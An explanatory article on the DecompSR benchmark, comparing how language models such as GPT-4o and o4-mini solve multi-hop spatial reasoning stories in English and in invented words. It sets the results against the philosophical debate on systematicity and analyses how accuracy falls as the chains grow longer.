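# Do large language models reason systematically? Multi-hop stories in English and in nonce words compared as the chains grow longer

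## One spatial puzzle told in English and in invented words

Multi-hop spatial reasoning means working out where one object lies relative to another when a text gives only the positions of other pairs. If the bakery is north of the church and the church is east of the station, then the bakery is north-east of the station. Computer scientists have tested machines on puzzles like this since the mid-2010s, at first with only one or two sentences to combine. Recently, researchers have begun to present the same puzzle twice, once in English and once with invented words in place of the direction words, to find out whether a machine that can reason with "right" and "above" does equally well with newly introduced words.

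A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it, and it produces an answer by repeating this prediction. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. A few-shot example is a solved example of the task that the user puts in the prompt before the real question. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that few-shot examples do not change a model's weights (the numbers set during training), so the model retains nothing from them after the conversation ends. This matters for invented words because the model can learn their meanings only from the prompt.

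### A two-hop story

Take three objects. A is to the right of B, and B is above C. Where is A relative to C?

C is at the origin of a grid, (0, 0). "Above" adds one to the vertical coordinate, so B is at (0, 1). "Right" adds one to the horizontal coordinate, so A is at (1, 1). A is one unit to the right of C and one unit above it, so the answer is upper-right.

A story is a list of such sentences followed by a question about two of the objects. A hop is a stated relation that the solver has to combine with others, and the hop count, k, is the smallest number of hops needed to answer the question. Here k is 2.

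The two stories below are the same puzzle, written once in English and once in nonce words, which are invented words with no meaning outside the test. Both come from *DecompSR* (short for "decomposed spatial reasoning"), a collection of stories from McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025).

| English | Nonce version | Step on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| A is to the right of B. | A is to the writent of B. | (1, 0) |
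| B is above C. | B is to the eliam of C. | (0, 1) |
| Where is A relative to C? | Where is A relative to C? | Sum: (1, 1), upper-right |

Only the direction words change. The question and the answer, "upper-right", stay in English. The arithmetic is the same in both columns, but in the nonce version the model must also work out that "writent" means right and "eliam" means above. It has to infer this from solved nonce stories in the prompt, each shown beside its English equivalent. Diagonals join two words, so "eliam voure" means upper-right ("voure" is a second word for right).

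The English stories describe each direction in about twenty different ways, some of them roundabout, while the nonce stories in the prompt use only two sentence patterns, "to the writent of" and "at XDC's voure", so the swap is not quite word for word. The nonce stories therefore have harder vocabulary but simpler phrasing.

### How the generator builds a story

A program generates DecompSR's stories. It starts at a point on a two-dimensional grid and takes k random steps, each to one of the eight neighbouring points (up, down, left, right and the four diagonals), without returning to a point it has visited. It puts a named object at every point, k + 1 in all, and writes one sentence per step, using a template picked at random from those for that direction. For example, one template for "below" produces "XAE and XJT are vertical and XAE is below XJT", while another places one object at the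 other's 6 o'clock. Some sentences run against the direction of the walk, so the solver must sometimes turn "X is below Y" into "Y is above X" before adding up the steps.

The question asks where the object at one end of the walk is relative to the object at the other end. The answer depends on x, the sum of the horizontal steps, and y, the sum of the vertical steps. If x is zero, the answer is above or below, depending on the sign of y. If y is zero, the answer is left or right, depending on the sign of x. Otherwise, it is the diagonal for that quadrant, whatever the distances, so an object at (5, 1) is upper-right, just like one at (1, 1). This gives eight possible answers. The totals are never both zero, because the walk never returns to its starting point.

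Every step has the same length, and some answers depend on this. In one of the two-hop stories that McPheat and colleagues print, XIG is at XJE's 6 o'clock, and XEL is "upper and slightly to the right of" XIG. Going one step down and then one step up and across puts XEL level with XJE, so the correct answer is "right". A reader who took "slightly" literally and didn't know the distances could not tell whether XEL was higher or lower than XJE. The instructions in the default prompt don't mention equal steps, so a model has to infer the convention from the five few-shot examples, three of which have answers that follow only if the steps are equal.

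DecompSR bans revisiting a point in response to an earlier collection, *StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022). *StepGame* also strung k relations into a chain and shuffled the sentences, but it let the chain cross itself, so two objects could share a point and "overlap" had to be a ninth answer. It also drew the two objects for the question at random from anywhere on the chain, so a ten-sentence story might ask about two neighbours, which takes a single hop. Two objects drawn at random from a chain of eleven are four hops apart on average, so a score on "ten-hop" stories built this way would mostly measure performance on shorter problems. In DecompSR, k is the minimum number of hops needed to answer the question. The basic chain has no side branches and the question is about its two ends, so a solver needs every sentence to reach the answer.

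A model that picks among the eight answers at random will be right 12.5% of the time on average. This guess rate is the baseline for every score on these stories, but a model may be able to beat it on long stories without reasoning. The longer a random walk, the less often its two ends fall in the same row or column. After a hundred steps, with each direction equally likely, they do so less than one time in ten. Unless the answers are rebalanced afterwards, nearly all the hundred-hop stories have a diagonal answer, and a model that always answered "upper-right" would score between 20% and 25%. A score a few points above 12.5% on very long stories is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

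### Why the answers can be trusted

StepGame also contains faulty sentences. In *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) examined its 214 crowdsourced sentence templates and found 14 whose meaning did not match the direction they stood for. One sentence, which placed an object above and to the right of another at about 45 degrees, was used for three different diagonals. In the version without distracting sentences, they found a faulty sentence in 7.6% of the one-hop stories and 54.3% of the ten-hop stories. This growth is expected, because if each sentence independently has a 7.6% chance of being wrong, ten sentences will contain at least one error about 55% of the time. Even a flawless reasoner would therefore score lower on longer stories.

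Anthony Cohn, one of the three who found those errors, is also an author of DecompSR, and the team took two precautions. First, the program draws the walk before it writes any sentences, so it computes the answer from the grid without interpreting text. Second, a widely used symbolic solver named clingo, which draws conclusions from explicit rules, derives the answer independently. A translation step turns each sentence back into a formal fact, in effect "A is right of B". A short set of rules gives each of the eight directions its step on the grid, such as (1, 0) for right and (−1, 1) for upper-left, and works out coordinates for every object. The solver then deduces the relation between the two objects in the question. It reached the right answer at every hop count up to 100.

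This guarantees that each answer follows from the directions the program intended. The guarantee is weaker for the English wording, because the translation step relies on the same templates that produced the sentences. For instance, DecompSR counts an object "in the front right corner" of another as upper-right, which a reader could reasonably question. The nonce stories avoid this problem because they use only two plain patterns.

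Spatial puzzles suit the test because a grid gives every question one correct answer, which is seldom true of questions about ordinary prose. The rule for combining two steps is also the rule for combining a hundred, so researchers can lengthen a story without adding a new kind of difficulty. McPheat and colleagues add that spatial description is common in the text that models learn from (they point to three centuries of travel writing about the English Lake District), whereas some earlier tests of the same abilities used wholly artificial languages unlike anything in a model's training. They deliberately did not vary distances, because that would have tested arithmetic as well as the ability to combine steps.

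### The settings and the two models

By default, a DecompSR story is in English, contains no irrelevant sentences, and names its objects with letter codes such as XU and XJX, which carry no associations. Its sentences are shuffled, so the model must find the next link itself at each hop. Stories have 1 to 10, 20, 50 or 100 hops. The default prompt opens with five solved stories, which the researchers describe as having 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 hops, though the longest one they print has nine sentences. Either way, the longest test stories are many times longer than any of these examples.

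The full collection holds 5.2 million stories, too many to afford to run on a commercial model, so McPheat and colleagues tested 200 for each hop count. A sample of that size can show large differences but not small ones, because chance can shift a score near 50% by about seven points in either direction and a score near the guess rate by about five. The researchers asked each question in a fresh session so that no story could influence the next.

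The researchers tested two OpenAI models on the nonce stories. Their default was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they chose because it best balanced cost, speed and time. It is not trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. The other was o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025. They ran GPT-4o three times on the English stories and three times on the nonce stories. They ran o4-mini three times on the English stories but only once on the nonce stories, so the study doesn't show how much its nonce scores would vary between runs. Neither model was OpenAI's strongest by the time McPheat and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They also tested the newer GPT-5, but only on the English stories.

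McPheat and colleagues treat the nonce stories as a test of systematicity, the ability to use known parts and rules in new combinations. Both models had seen the English direction words many times in training, and the rule for combining steps is the same whatever the words are. The experiment tests whether a model that has seen "writent" in a few solved stories can use it in new ones as it uses "right", and whether it can still do so when the chain grows from one hop to a hundred.

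## What systematicity means and how it differs from related abilities

The term "systematicity" comes from a dispute over whether neural networks could serve as models of the human mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, pointed out that no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. They called a person's command of language systematic because the ability to understand some sentences is "intrinsically connected" to the ability to understand certain others.

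They contrasted this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A tourist can memorise the foreign phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because you can learn any entry in a phrase book without learning the others. They thought that animals were systematic too, and that an animal that can learn that a triangle is above a square, for example, can generally also learn that the square is above the triangle. In general terms, whoever can represent aRb can represent bRa, where a and b are objects and R is a relation between them.

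Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded from this that thoughts must have parts. If "John loves the girl" were a single unit with no parts, understanding it would not help anyone understand "the girl loves John", just as understanding "rabbit" does not help with "tree". But if both sentences consist of the same parts, combined by the same rule, anyone who has the parts and the rule can understand both. They argued that the same is true of thoughts. They described the neural networks of the 1980s as having no such parts. A network could have a unit standing for aRb without one for bRa, and although an engineer could wire it to have both, nothing in the design required it. Lake and Baroni argued in 2023 that a suitably trained network meets this challenge. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*.

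Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) said that the pairing of abilities is no accident. Fodor and McLaughlin (1990) made the stronger claim that it is a law of nature. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, noted that Fodor and Pylyshyn gave examples but no precise definition. He supplied one based on McLaughlin's later work, on which an agent is systematic if its architecture causally ensures that it can think or understand aRb if and only if it can think or understand bRa. An agent that had both abilities by luck would not qualify. Hadley doubted the law, and there is evidence that young children are only partly systematic when they begin to learn a language. He also denied that the law would favour symbolic systems over networks, because symbols do nothing without procedures that operate on them, and a network's connections can supply such procedures.

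### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

The 1988 argument was about representations, the internal states that stand for things, but most tests of language models measure only behaviour. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that researchers have often failed to distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations.

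A machine can behave systematically even if nothing in how it works requires it to. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment about a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A machine could store them as a list and handle all four perfectly. Its behaviour would be systematic, but nothing about the list explains why all four are there, and deleting one would leave the other three untouched.

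Something similar happens in real networks. Vegner and colleagues cite a study by Vafa and others, who trained a network on taxi journeys through Manhattan. The network predicted the next turn extremely well, but the map it had learned contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced it to take detours, the share of valid routes fell sharply.

Failure is also hard to interpret. A child who does not look for a hidden toy may believe that it no longer exists, or may just be distracted. Similarly, a model may have systematic representations but not use them. Kobayashi and colleagues could read the variables needed for a task from a network's internal state, but the network did not use those variables when the task took an unfamiliar form.

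Vegner and colleagues conclude that a behavioural test is informative only if the task requires the ability in question. Otherwise, neither success nor failure is evidence about the network's representations. Even with a well-designed test, they recommend also examining the network's internal computations.

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the claim about representations with a two-hop inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises. Likewise, a model that adds up a chain of "right" and "above" in a multi-hop story needs each word to contribute the same step wherever it occurs.

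### Hadley's three grades

Systematicity also comes in degrees, depending on how unfamiliar the new sentences are. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, distinguished three degrees by comparing what a network is trained on with what it can handle afterwards.

A weakly systematic network can handle new sentences when its training sentences include every word in every grammatical position where the word can occur. If "lamp" and "clock" have each appeared both before and after "is above", but never in the same sentence, such a network can handle "the lamp is above the clock". A quasi-systematic network can also handle that sentence inside a longer one, such as "Bob knows that the lamp is above the clock", provided that each word has filled the same position in some simple sentence. A strongly systematic network can also handle a word in a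 position where it has never appeared. If "clock" has appeared only after "is above", such a network can handle "the clock is above the lamp".

Hadley thought that people reach the strong grade easily. In his example, a mother at the zoo points out an otter to her daughter, who has never heard the word. Soon afterwards the girl says that this otter is chasing the other one, using "otter" as the subject of a sentence though she had not heard it in that position.

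Some high scores look more modest when judged by these grades. St. John and McClelland generated all 2,000 sentences of a tiny language, trained a network on 1,750 of them and tested it on the other 250. The network interpreted 97% of the new sentences correctly. But each word filled a given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. A word would have been missing from one of its positions in training only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 held out, which is extremely unlikely if the researchers chose them at random. Hadley concluded that the test showed only weak systematicity.

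### How SCAN turned the idea into a score

The best-known measurement came from Lake and Baroni in 2018. In their test, SCAN, a network must translate commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three walking steps. A small grammar generates all 20,910 commands from 13 words. The words are ordinary English, but the networks learned only from SCAN's commands, so at the start "jump" had no more meaning for them than an invented verb.

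Lake and Baroni divided the commands into training and test sets in three ways. In the random division, training and test commands came from the same mixture. In the length division, the test commands called for longer sequences of actions than any in training. In the third, the network saw one verb only on its own during training, then had to use it in combinations it had seen with other verbs, such as "run twice and jump". *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) reports that the networks were almost perfect on the random division and did very poorly on the other two.

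Vegner and colleagues match these results to Hadley's grades. The random division probably tests only weak systematicity. Even with 98% of the commands held back from training, each test command without an "and" had already appeared in the training set, eight times on average. The isolated-verb test aims at strong systematicity, though without embedded clauses. A low score on this test seems to show that the ability is missing. A high score would be less conclusive, because Bastings and colleagues later argued that simple modelling tricks could do well on SCAN without any systematic representations.

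SCAN established the usual method, which *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (2024) describes as training a model on a set of items in some combinations and testing it on the same items in new combinations.

Lake and Baroni's 2023 experiment, which Goodale and Mascarenhas describe in detail, used invented words. "Dax" and "fep" each stood for a coloured disc, and "blicket" might mean "repeat the previous disc three times". One of the colour words appeared in the examples only by itself, next to its disc, and the model then had to combine it with words like "blicket". The word was new, but the example made its meaning plain, so the experiment mostly tested whether the model could combine it with other words.

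### Five abilities that are easy to confuse

Hupkes and colleagues thought that researchers disagreed about neural networks partly because they were testing different things under the name "compositionality". Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. Hupkes and colleagues divided compositionality into five abilities or tendencies and designed a test for each. McPheat and colleagues took most of their terms from this scheme.

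Hupkes and colleagues define systematicity as the ability to recombine known parts and rules. They test it with sensible combinations of two words that the model has seen separately in training but never together. A spatial version would train a model on "upper-right" and "lower-left", then test whether it can interpret "upper-left", which did not appear in training.

Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than those in training. A model trained on stories of up to ten hops is productive if it can solve one of fifty. Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished this from systematicity. In a footnote, they wrote that it would not be surprising if a mind could make an inference from short premises but not the same kind of inference from long ones. However, they thought it absurd to imagine a mind that could simplify a statement with one, three or five parts but not one with two, four or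 six. Similarly, a model that solved three-hop and five-hop stories but failed on four-hop ones would be unsystematic, while a steady decline in accuracy with hop count would not by itself be evidence against systematicity.

Substitutivity means that replacing a part with a synonym does not change the meaning of the whole. "The bakery is north of the church" and "the bakery lies to the north of the church" should lead to the same answer. Hupkes and colleagues tested this by introducing artificial synonyms and checking how the model's output changed. In one version, the synonym occurred as often as the original word and in similar contexts. In the other, it occurred only in very short sentences, so the outputs were the model's only evidence that the two words were equivalent.

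Localism is about whether a model works out the meaning of each part before combining them. In arithmetic, replacing (2 + 3) with 5 doesn't change the value of 14 − (2 + 3). With directions, a similar replacement can change the answer. Suppose that A is right of B, B is right of C, and C is upper-left of D. The steps are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which add up to (1, 1), so A is upper-right of D. If a solver first shortened the first two statements to "A is right of C" and counted that as one step, it would get (0, 1) and answer "above". Working part by part is safe on these stories only if the solver keeps the coordinates of each part, not just the name of its direction.

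Overgeneralisation means applying a rule to a case that is an exception to it, as when children say "goed". A river's left bank can be an exception to the usual rule for "left" on a map, because it is the bank on the left of someone facing downstream. If the river flows south, its left bank is on the right-hand side of a map with north at the top. A model that placed it on the left of the map would be wrong, but the error would suggest that it had learned a rule for "left". Hupkes and colleagues treat such errors as evidence of a rule.

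McPheat and colleagues use "overgeneralisation" differently. They apply it to a model that does worse on shuffled or padded stories after seeing worked examples that were in order or had no irrelevant sentences, and they treat it purely as a failure. They cite Hupkes and colleagues as the basis for their categories, but the two schemes measure different things under this label. The label "systematicity" has a similar problem.

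### Whether replacing "right" with "voure" tests systematicity

In discussing the theory, McPheat and colleagues describe systematicity in the usual way, as "novel combinations of known parts". For the nonce stories, they instead count a model as systematic if, after seeing the solved examples, it can treat new symbols as "systematic replacements for known relational primitives", that is, if it can use "voure" as it uses "right". This is nearly the reverse of the SCAN design, because the parts are new and the combinations are of a familiar kind.

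It is also close to what Hupkes and colleagues call substitutivity, which is whether the answer stays the same when a word is replaced with a synonym. "Voure" is an artificial synonym for "right". In DecompSR, McPheat and colleagues count a switch from English to Swedish or Hindi as a test of substitutivity. A story that uses "höger", the Swedish word for right, therefore tests substitutivity, while the same story with "voure" tests systematicity, even though both require the same reasoning about the same relation. The main difference is that a model may have been trained on many examples of "höger" but has to learn "voure" from the prompt.

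That makes word learning the distinctive ingredient. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have kept it out of the definition, since they held that systematicity belongs to the mastery of a language's syntax, "not of its lexicon". They wrote that learning vocabulary is like learning from a phrase book, because a person can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". By the same reasoning, a model that fails to learn that "voure" means "right" has a gap in its vocabulary, which is not evidence about whether its abilities come in connected pairs.

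A model could reason systematically with a word it does not understand. If A is at B's voure and B is at C's voure, then A is at C's voure, whichever of the eight directions the word stands for. DecompSR would not credit this inference, because it requires the answer in English.

There is still a good argument for the nonce stories. Strong systematicity is hard to test in a large language model because, as Vegner and colleagues point out, researchers do not know what the model saw in training. The model has probably seen "right" in every position and alongside every other direction word. With an invented word, researchers know which examples the model had to learn from because they wrote them.

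The prompt also allows real tests of recombination. It has two nonce words for each of up, down, left and right, which makes sixteen possible diagonal phrases, but only about half of them occur in the worked examples. "Picited" (above) and "voure" (right) both occur, but never together, so a model that read "picited voure" as upper-right would be recombining known parts, as Hupkes and colleagues require. "Imach" (left) occurs only inside diagonals such as "absol imach" (lower-left). To use it alone, a model must separate it from the other word and put it in a new position, as Hadley's strong grade requires.

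The overall scores mix new combinations of known words with phrases the model has already seen. The English stories also require the model to combine direction words in new ways. The English–nonce gap, which is English accuracy minus nonce accuracy at the same hop count, therefore reflects whatever makes the nonce stories harder, including working out the new words, remembering them through a story, and any difficulty in recombining them. Comparing accuracy on diagonal phrases from the prompt with accuracy on new ones made from the same words would come closer to measuring systematicity alone.

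DecompSR's other use of nonce words, as object names, has the opposite problem. McPheat and colleagues count invented object names as a test of substitutivity, and both models did about as well with them as with the default letter codes. But object names in these stories have no meaning to preserve. They only show which sentences mention the same object, and the default codes are already close to nonsense. Changing the names turns aRb into cRd, and the ability to go from one to the other is part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Claire introduced Dan to Ed".

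The two kinds of nonce word make different demands, because a direction word stands for a step on the grid and an object name does not. But if the terms keep their meanings from the earlier literature, the labels are closer to being reversed. Changing the object names tests a modest form of systematicity, while changing the direction words tests word learning and then substitutivity, with some recombination.

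### What a model would have to do to pass

The definitions set different requirements for the same nonce vocabulary. In the table, the worked examples in the prompt count as the model's training on these words.

| Definition | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|
| Fodor and Pylyshyn, as behaviour | Handle "XU is at XJX's voure" and "XJX is at XU's voure" equally well |
| Fodor and Pylyshyn, as representation | Reuse one internal element for "voure" in every sentence and rely on it for the answer |
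| Hadley, weak | Solve new stories in which each nonce word keeps to the positions it had in the prompt |
| Hadley, strong | Use "imach" alone after meeting it only inside diagonals |
| Hupkes and colleagues, systematicity | Read "picited voure" as upper-right without having seen the pair |
| Hupkes and colleagues, productivity | Solve nonce stories longer than any in the prompt |
| Hupkes and colleagues, substitutivity | Give the same answer whether a story says "right" or "voure" |
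| McPheat and colleagues, systematicity | Answer nonce stories correctly after seeing the worked examples |

A behavioural test can check every requirement except the one about representation. Outside researchers cannot check that one for GPT-4o or o4-mini, because OpenAI does not publish the models' weights.

A high score on the nonce stories would satisfy most of the behavioural definitions at once, since a model could hardly solve hundreds of random stories without using the words in new combinations. Low scores are harder to interpret. Suppose a model learned every nonce word but swapped left and right. It would treat the words consistently in every sentence and at every length, but its answers would be mirror images of the correct ones, so it would be right only when the answer was "above" or "below". Fodor and Pylyshyn would have to call its behaviour systematic, yet on DecompSR's measure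 it would score about as badly as a model that guessed. Distinguishing it from a guessing model requires looking at which wrong answers it gives, and whether they change when the objects in a sentence trade places.

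## How accuracy falls as the chain gets longer in plain English

A solver that makes occasional slips will do worse on long stories than on short ones, even if it applies the same rule at every hop. To estimate the drop from slips alone, suppose the solver gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong. It then solves a k-hop story with probability p^k. If p is 0.99, accuracy is about 90% at 10 hops, 50% at 69 hops and 37% at 100 hops.

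McPheat and colleagues published scores at every hop count for ten models on the default English stories. The table shows four of the models next to the prediction for p = 0.99, which is roughly what all four scored on one-hop stories. The four are GPT-4o, o4-mini, o1 (an OpenAI reasoning model from December 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek).

| Hops | Predicted (%) | GPT-4o (%) | o4-mini (%) | o1 (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
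|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| 2 | 98 | 60 | 83 | 65 | 67 |
| 3 | 97 | 35 | 75 | 58 | 67 |
| 4 | 96 | 29 | 70 | 35 | 65 |
| 5 | 95 | 29 | 65 | 21 | 62 |
| 10 | 90 | 21 | 52 | 4 | 34 |
| 20 | 82 | 15 | 36 | 0 | 14 |
| 50 | 61 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| 100 | 37 | 15 | 7 | 1 | 14 |

Every model falls far short of the prediction from the second hop onwards, and changing p, the assumed accuracy per hop, does not fix this. The two-hop score of o4-mini implies a p of about 0.91, which predicts 39% at ten hops and 16% at twenty, but the model scored 52% and 36%. GPT-4o's two-hop score predicts 46% at three hops and 8% at ten, but it scored 35% and 21%.

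One reason is that an error does not always make the answer wrong. The answer depends only on which quadrant the last object falls in, and a single misread step moves that object by at most two units in each direction. In a two-hop story this usually changes the answer. After a hundred steps the first and last objects are typically eight or more units apart in each direction, so one error often makes no difference. Lucky guesses also matter. GPT-4o always gives one of the eight directions, and its scores level off a little above the guess rate, so by ten hops its accuracy in English is already so low that invented words can reduce it only slightly.

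Scores over a short range of lengths are a weak test of the p^k model. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemini 2.5 models predicted the state of a game several moves ahead, their accuracy fell in almost a straight line. But p^k also falls in almost a straight line at first if p is high. With p at 0.97, the first step lowers accuracy by three percentage points and the tenth lowers it by a little over two.

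### Why the second hop costs the most

Nine of the ten models lost more accuracy on the second hop than on any other hop up to the tenth. The second-hop losses ranged from 16 points for o4-mini to 53 for GPT-3.5. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which lost 21 points on the second hop and 24 on the third.

McPheat and colleagues explain that reasoning begins at the second hop. In a one-hop story, the model only has to read a sentence and perhaps reverse the relation it states. Most models got the same one-hop questions wrong, which suggests that a few awkward phrasings caused the errors. For example, GPT-4o and o4-mini both read "front right corner" as lower-right instead of upper-right. With two hops, a model must also notice which object the sentences share, express both relations in the same direction along the chain, and add them.

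The p^k model can allow for this by treating reading and combining separately. If a model reads each sentence correctly with probability r and makes each combination correctly with probability c, it solves a k-hop story with probability r^k × c^(k−1), since k sentences need only k − 1 combinations. GPT-4o's first two scores give an r of 0.99 and a c of about 0.61. These values predict 36% at three hops, close to the actual 35%. For o4-mini, the same method predicts about 20% at ten hops, but the model scored 52%. Its accuracy fell much more at the second hop than at each later one, so part of the difficulty seems to arise only once.

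The unstated rule that all steps have the same length may account for part of this one-off loss of accuracy. There are 56 possible two-step walks, because the first step can go in eight directions and the second in any of the seven that do not lead straight back. In 24 of these, or 43%, one step goes left and the other right, or one goes up and the other down, and the correct answer depends on these opposing movements cancelling exactly. One-hop stories don't depend on the rule. Once a model has worked out the rule, it loses no more accuracy to it at later hops, but a model that hasn't will also struggle with longer stories, nearly all of which contain opposing steps.

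The examples that McPheat and colleagues print fit this explanation. For each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, they chose at random one success and one failure at each length from one to five hops. In 11 of the 12 failures with two or more hops, the correct answer is "above", "below", "left" or "right", and it depends on opposing steps cancelling. The same is true of only 4 of the 12 successes. The sample is small, and one story appears twice among the failures. McPheat and colleagues note that models often gave a partly correct answer, such as "right" for "upper-right", and infer that they grasp the rough direction but not the full combination. A model that treated the distances as unknown would make many of the same errors.

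### Room to work

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4o's output averaged 5.5 tokens on one-hop stories and 5.8 on ten-hop and twenty-hop ones, just enough to state the answer. The solved examples in the prompt show answers without working, and GPT-4o answered the same way. Output from o4-mini was nearly all working and averaged 122 tokens at one hop, 2,277 at ten and 3,250 at twenty.

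GPT-4o's scores therefore show what it can do without writing down any intermediate results. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* applies the same restriction to general-knowledge questions, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written working.) GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly, while Google's much newer Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34% correctly. All the models were at or near chance with four hops.

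Gemini 3 Pro did better with extra tokens that had no useful content. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, its two-hop score rose from 46% to 60% and its three-hop score from 18% to 34%. Supplying the facts also helped. When the prompt included lookup tables and repeated both the question and the tables, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. DecompSR stories also supply all the facts, so GPT-4o's early collapse is not a failure of recall, and newer models that answer just as briefly may not collapse as early.

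Comparing GPT-4o with o4-mini mixes the effect of writing out steps with the difference between two models. Li and colleagues tested the same model with and without written steps on their corrected version of StepGame. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored 100% on one-hop stories and 25% on ten-hop ones. Its ten-hop score rose to 65% when they gave it worked examples that split each hop into three parts: finding a sentence about the current object, restating it as a plain direction, and updating the coordinates. GPT-4 attempted only twenty stories at each length, so chance alone could move a score by about twenty points. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo, tested on a hundred stories per length, improved only from 20% to 24%, so written steps help only if the model can carry them out.

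o4-mini's working also stopped getting longer. It averaged 3,418 tokens at fifty hops and 3,068 at a hundred, about the same as at twenty. The average per hop fell from roughly 300 tokens at two hops to 31 at a hundred. A model can hardly find a sentence, restate it and update a position in 31 tokens, so o4-mini probably did not work through the whole chain in many of the longest stories. The p^k model assumes that the solver attempts every step.

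McPheat and colleagues limited Claude Sonnet 3.7 even more tightly, to 512 output tokens. On average, o4-mini used 594 on a two-hop story. Sonnet's 20% accuracy at ten hops is therefore weak evidence of how well it would have done with a higher limit.

### Finding the next link

A solver that rereads the remaining sentences at every hop may have to read up to 1,275 sentences to solve a shuffled fifty-hop story, but only 50 if the story is in order.

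The solver has to know where each sentence belongs in the chain to tell which ones run against the chain's direction and need to be reversed. After that, the steps can be added in any order, since right plus up is the same as up plus right.

To measure the effect, McPheat and colleagues gave both models a prompt with five solved, ordered stories, then tested them on ordered and shuffled stories.

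| Hops | o4-mini, ordered (%) | o4-mini, shuffled (%) | GPT-4o, ordered (%) | GPT-4o, shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89 | 86 | 57 | 55 |
| 3 | 83 | 82 | 34 | 40 |
| 10 | 80 | 65 | 24 | 20 |
| 20 | 77 | 48 | 16 | 14 |
| 50 | 69 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| 100 | 39 | 7 | 14 | 16 |

With the sentences in order, o4-mini's accuracy barely declined between three hops and twenty. It kept about 99.6% of its accuracy with each extra hop from three to fifty, and a simple error model that assumes this constant rate reproduces its scores at ten and twenty hops to within about a point. For a model doing its own reasoning, the error model works better over this range than anywhere else in DecompSR. It fits poorly beyond fifty hops, predicting 57% at a hundred, where o4-mini scored 39%. When the sentences were shuffled, o4-mini kept only about 97% of its accuracy with each extra hop between three and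 twenty.

Adding a second hop lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 99% to 89% even on ordered stories, so order does not explain the drop. Order also made little difference to GPT-4o, which had already lost most of its accuracy by the third hop.

Models probably do worse on shuffled stories than on ordered ones because shuffled stories are harder. McPheat and colleagues instead attribute the gap to overgeneralisation from the ordered examples. If that were the cause, o4-mini should have done worse on shuffled stories after seeing ordered examples, but in their own results it did better. On shuffled ten-hop stories it scored 65% after ordered examples and 52% after the default shuffled ones. At twenty hops it scored 48% and 36%. Ordered examples may make the method easier to see.

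A model can also build the chain as a separate task. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 propose next objects, judge whether each could still lead to the target, and keep the most promising routes. When GPT-4 worked out the directions along the chosen chain, it scored 95% at ten hops, up from 65% with written steps alone, though again on only twenty stories. *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) similarly found that GPT-4 did very well when given a ready-made chain.

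### Reading the sentences

McPheat and colleagues also had models translate each sentence into a formal fact, such as left("A", "B"), and used clingo to do the reasoning. With GPT-4o's translations, clingo answered about 90% of ten-hop stories correctly, while GPT-4o by itself answered 21% correctly. The figures were 80% and 15% at twenty hops, 60% and 18% at fifty, and 20% and 15% at a hundred. The advantage lasted longer for o4-mini, whose translations gave the correct answer for about half of the hundred-hop stories, while it solved 7% by itself.

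Translation fits the p^k model well. If GPT-4o translates 99% of sentences correctly, the model predicts 90% accuracy at ten hops, 82% at twenty and 61% at fifty, almost exactly what McPheat and colleagues found. Translation fits because GPT-4o can handle each sentence separately, without linking them into a chain. It also doesn't have to know that steps are equal, since clingo's rules specify that. But at a hundred hops, GPT-4o fell well below the predicted 37%, perhaps because translating the whole story in one pass becomes harder as the output grows.

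The true rate per sentence is probably slightly above 99%, because half of the stories in this experiment also contained irrelevant sentences for the model to translate. Cohn and Blackwell (2026) note in *QSTRBench* that the probability of translating every statement correctly falls as the number of statements grows.

Smaller models often made syntax errors, such as leaving out the period that ends a statement, and clingo then rejected the whole program. Larger models more often swapped the two objects, left out a fact or invented one. If a story has no irrelevant sentences, leaving out even one fact makes it unanswerable.

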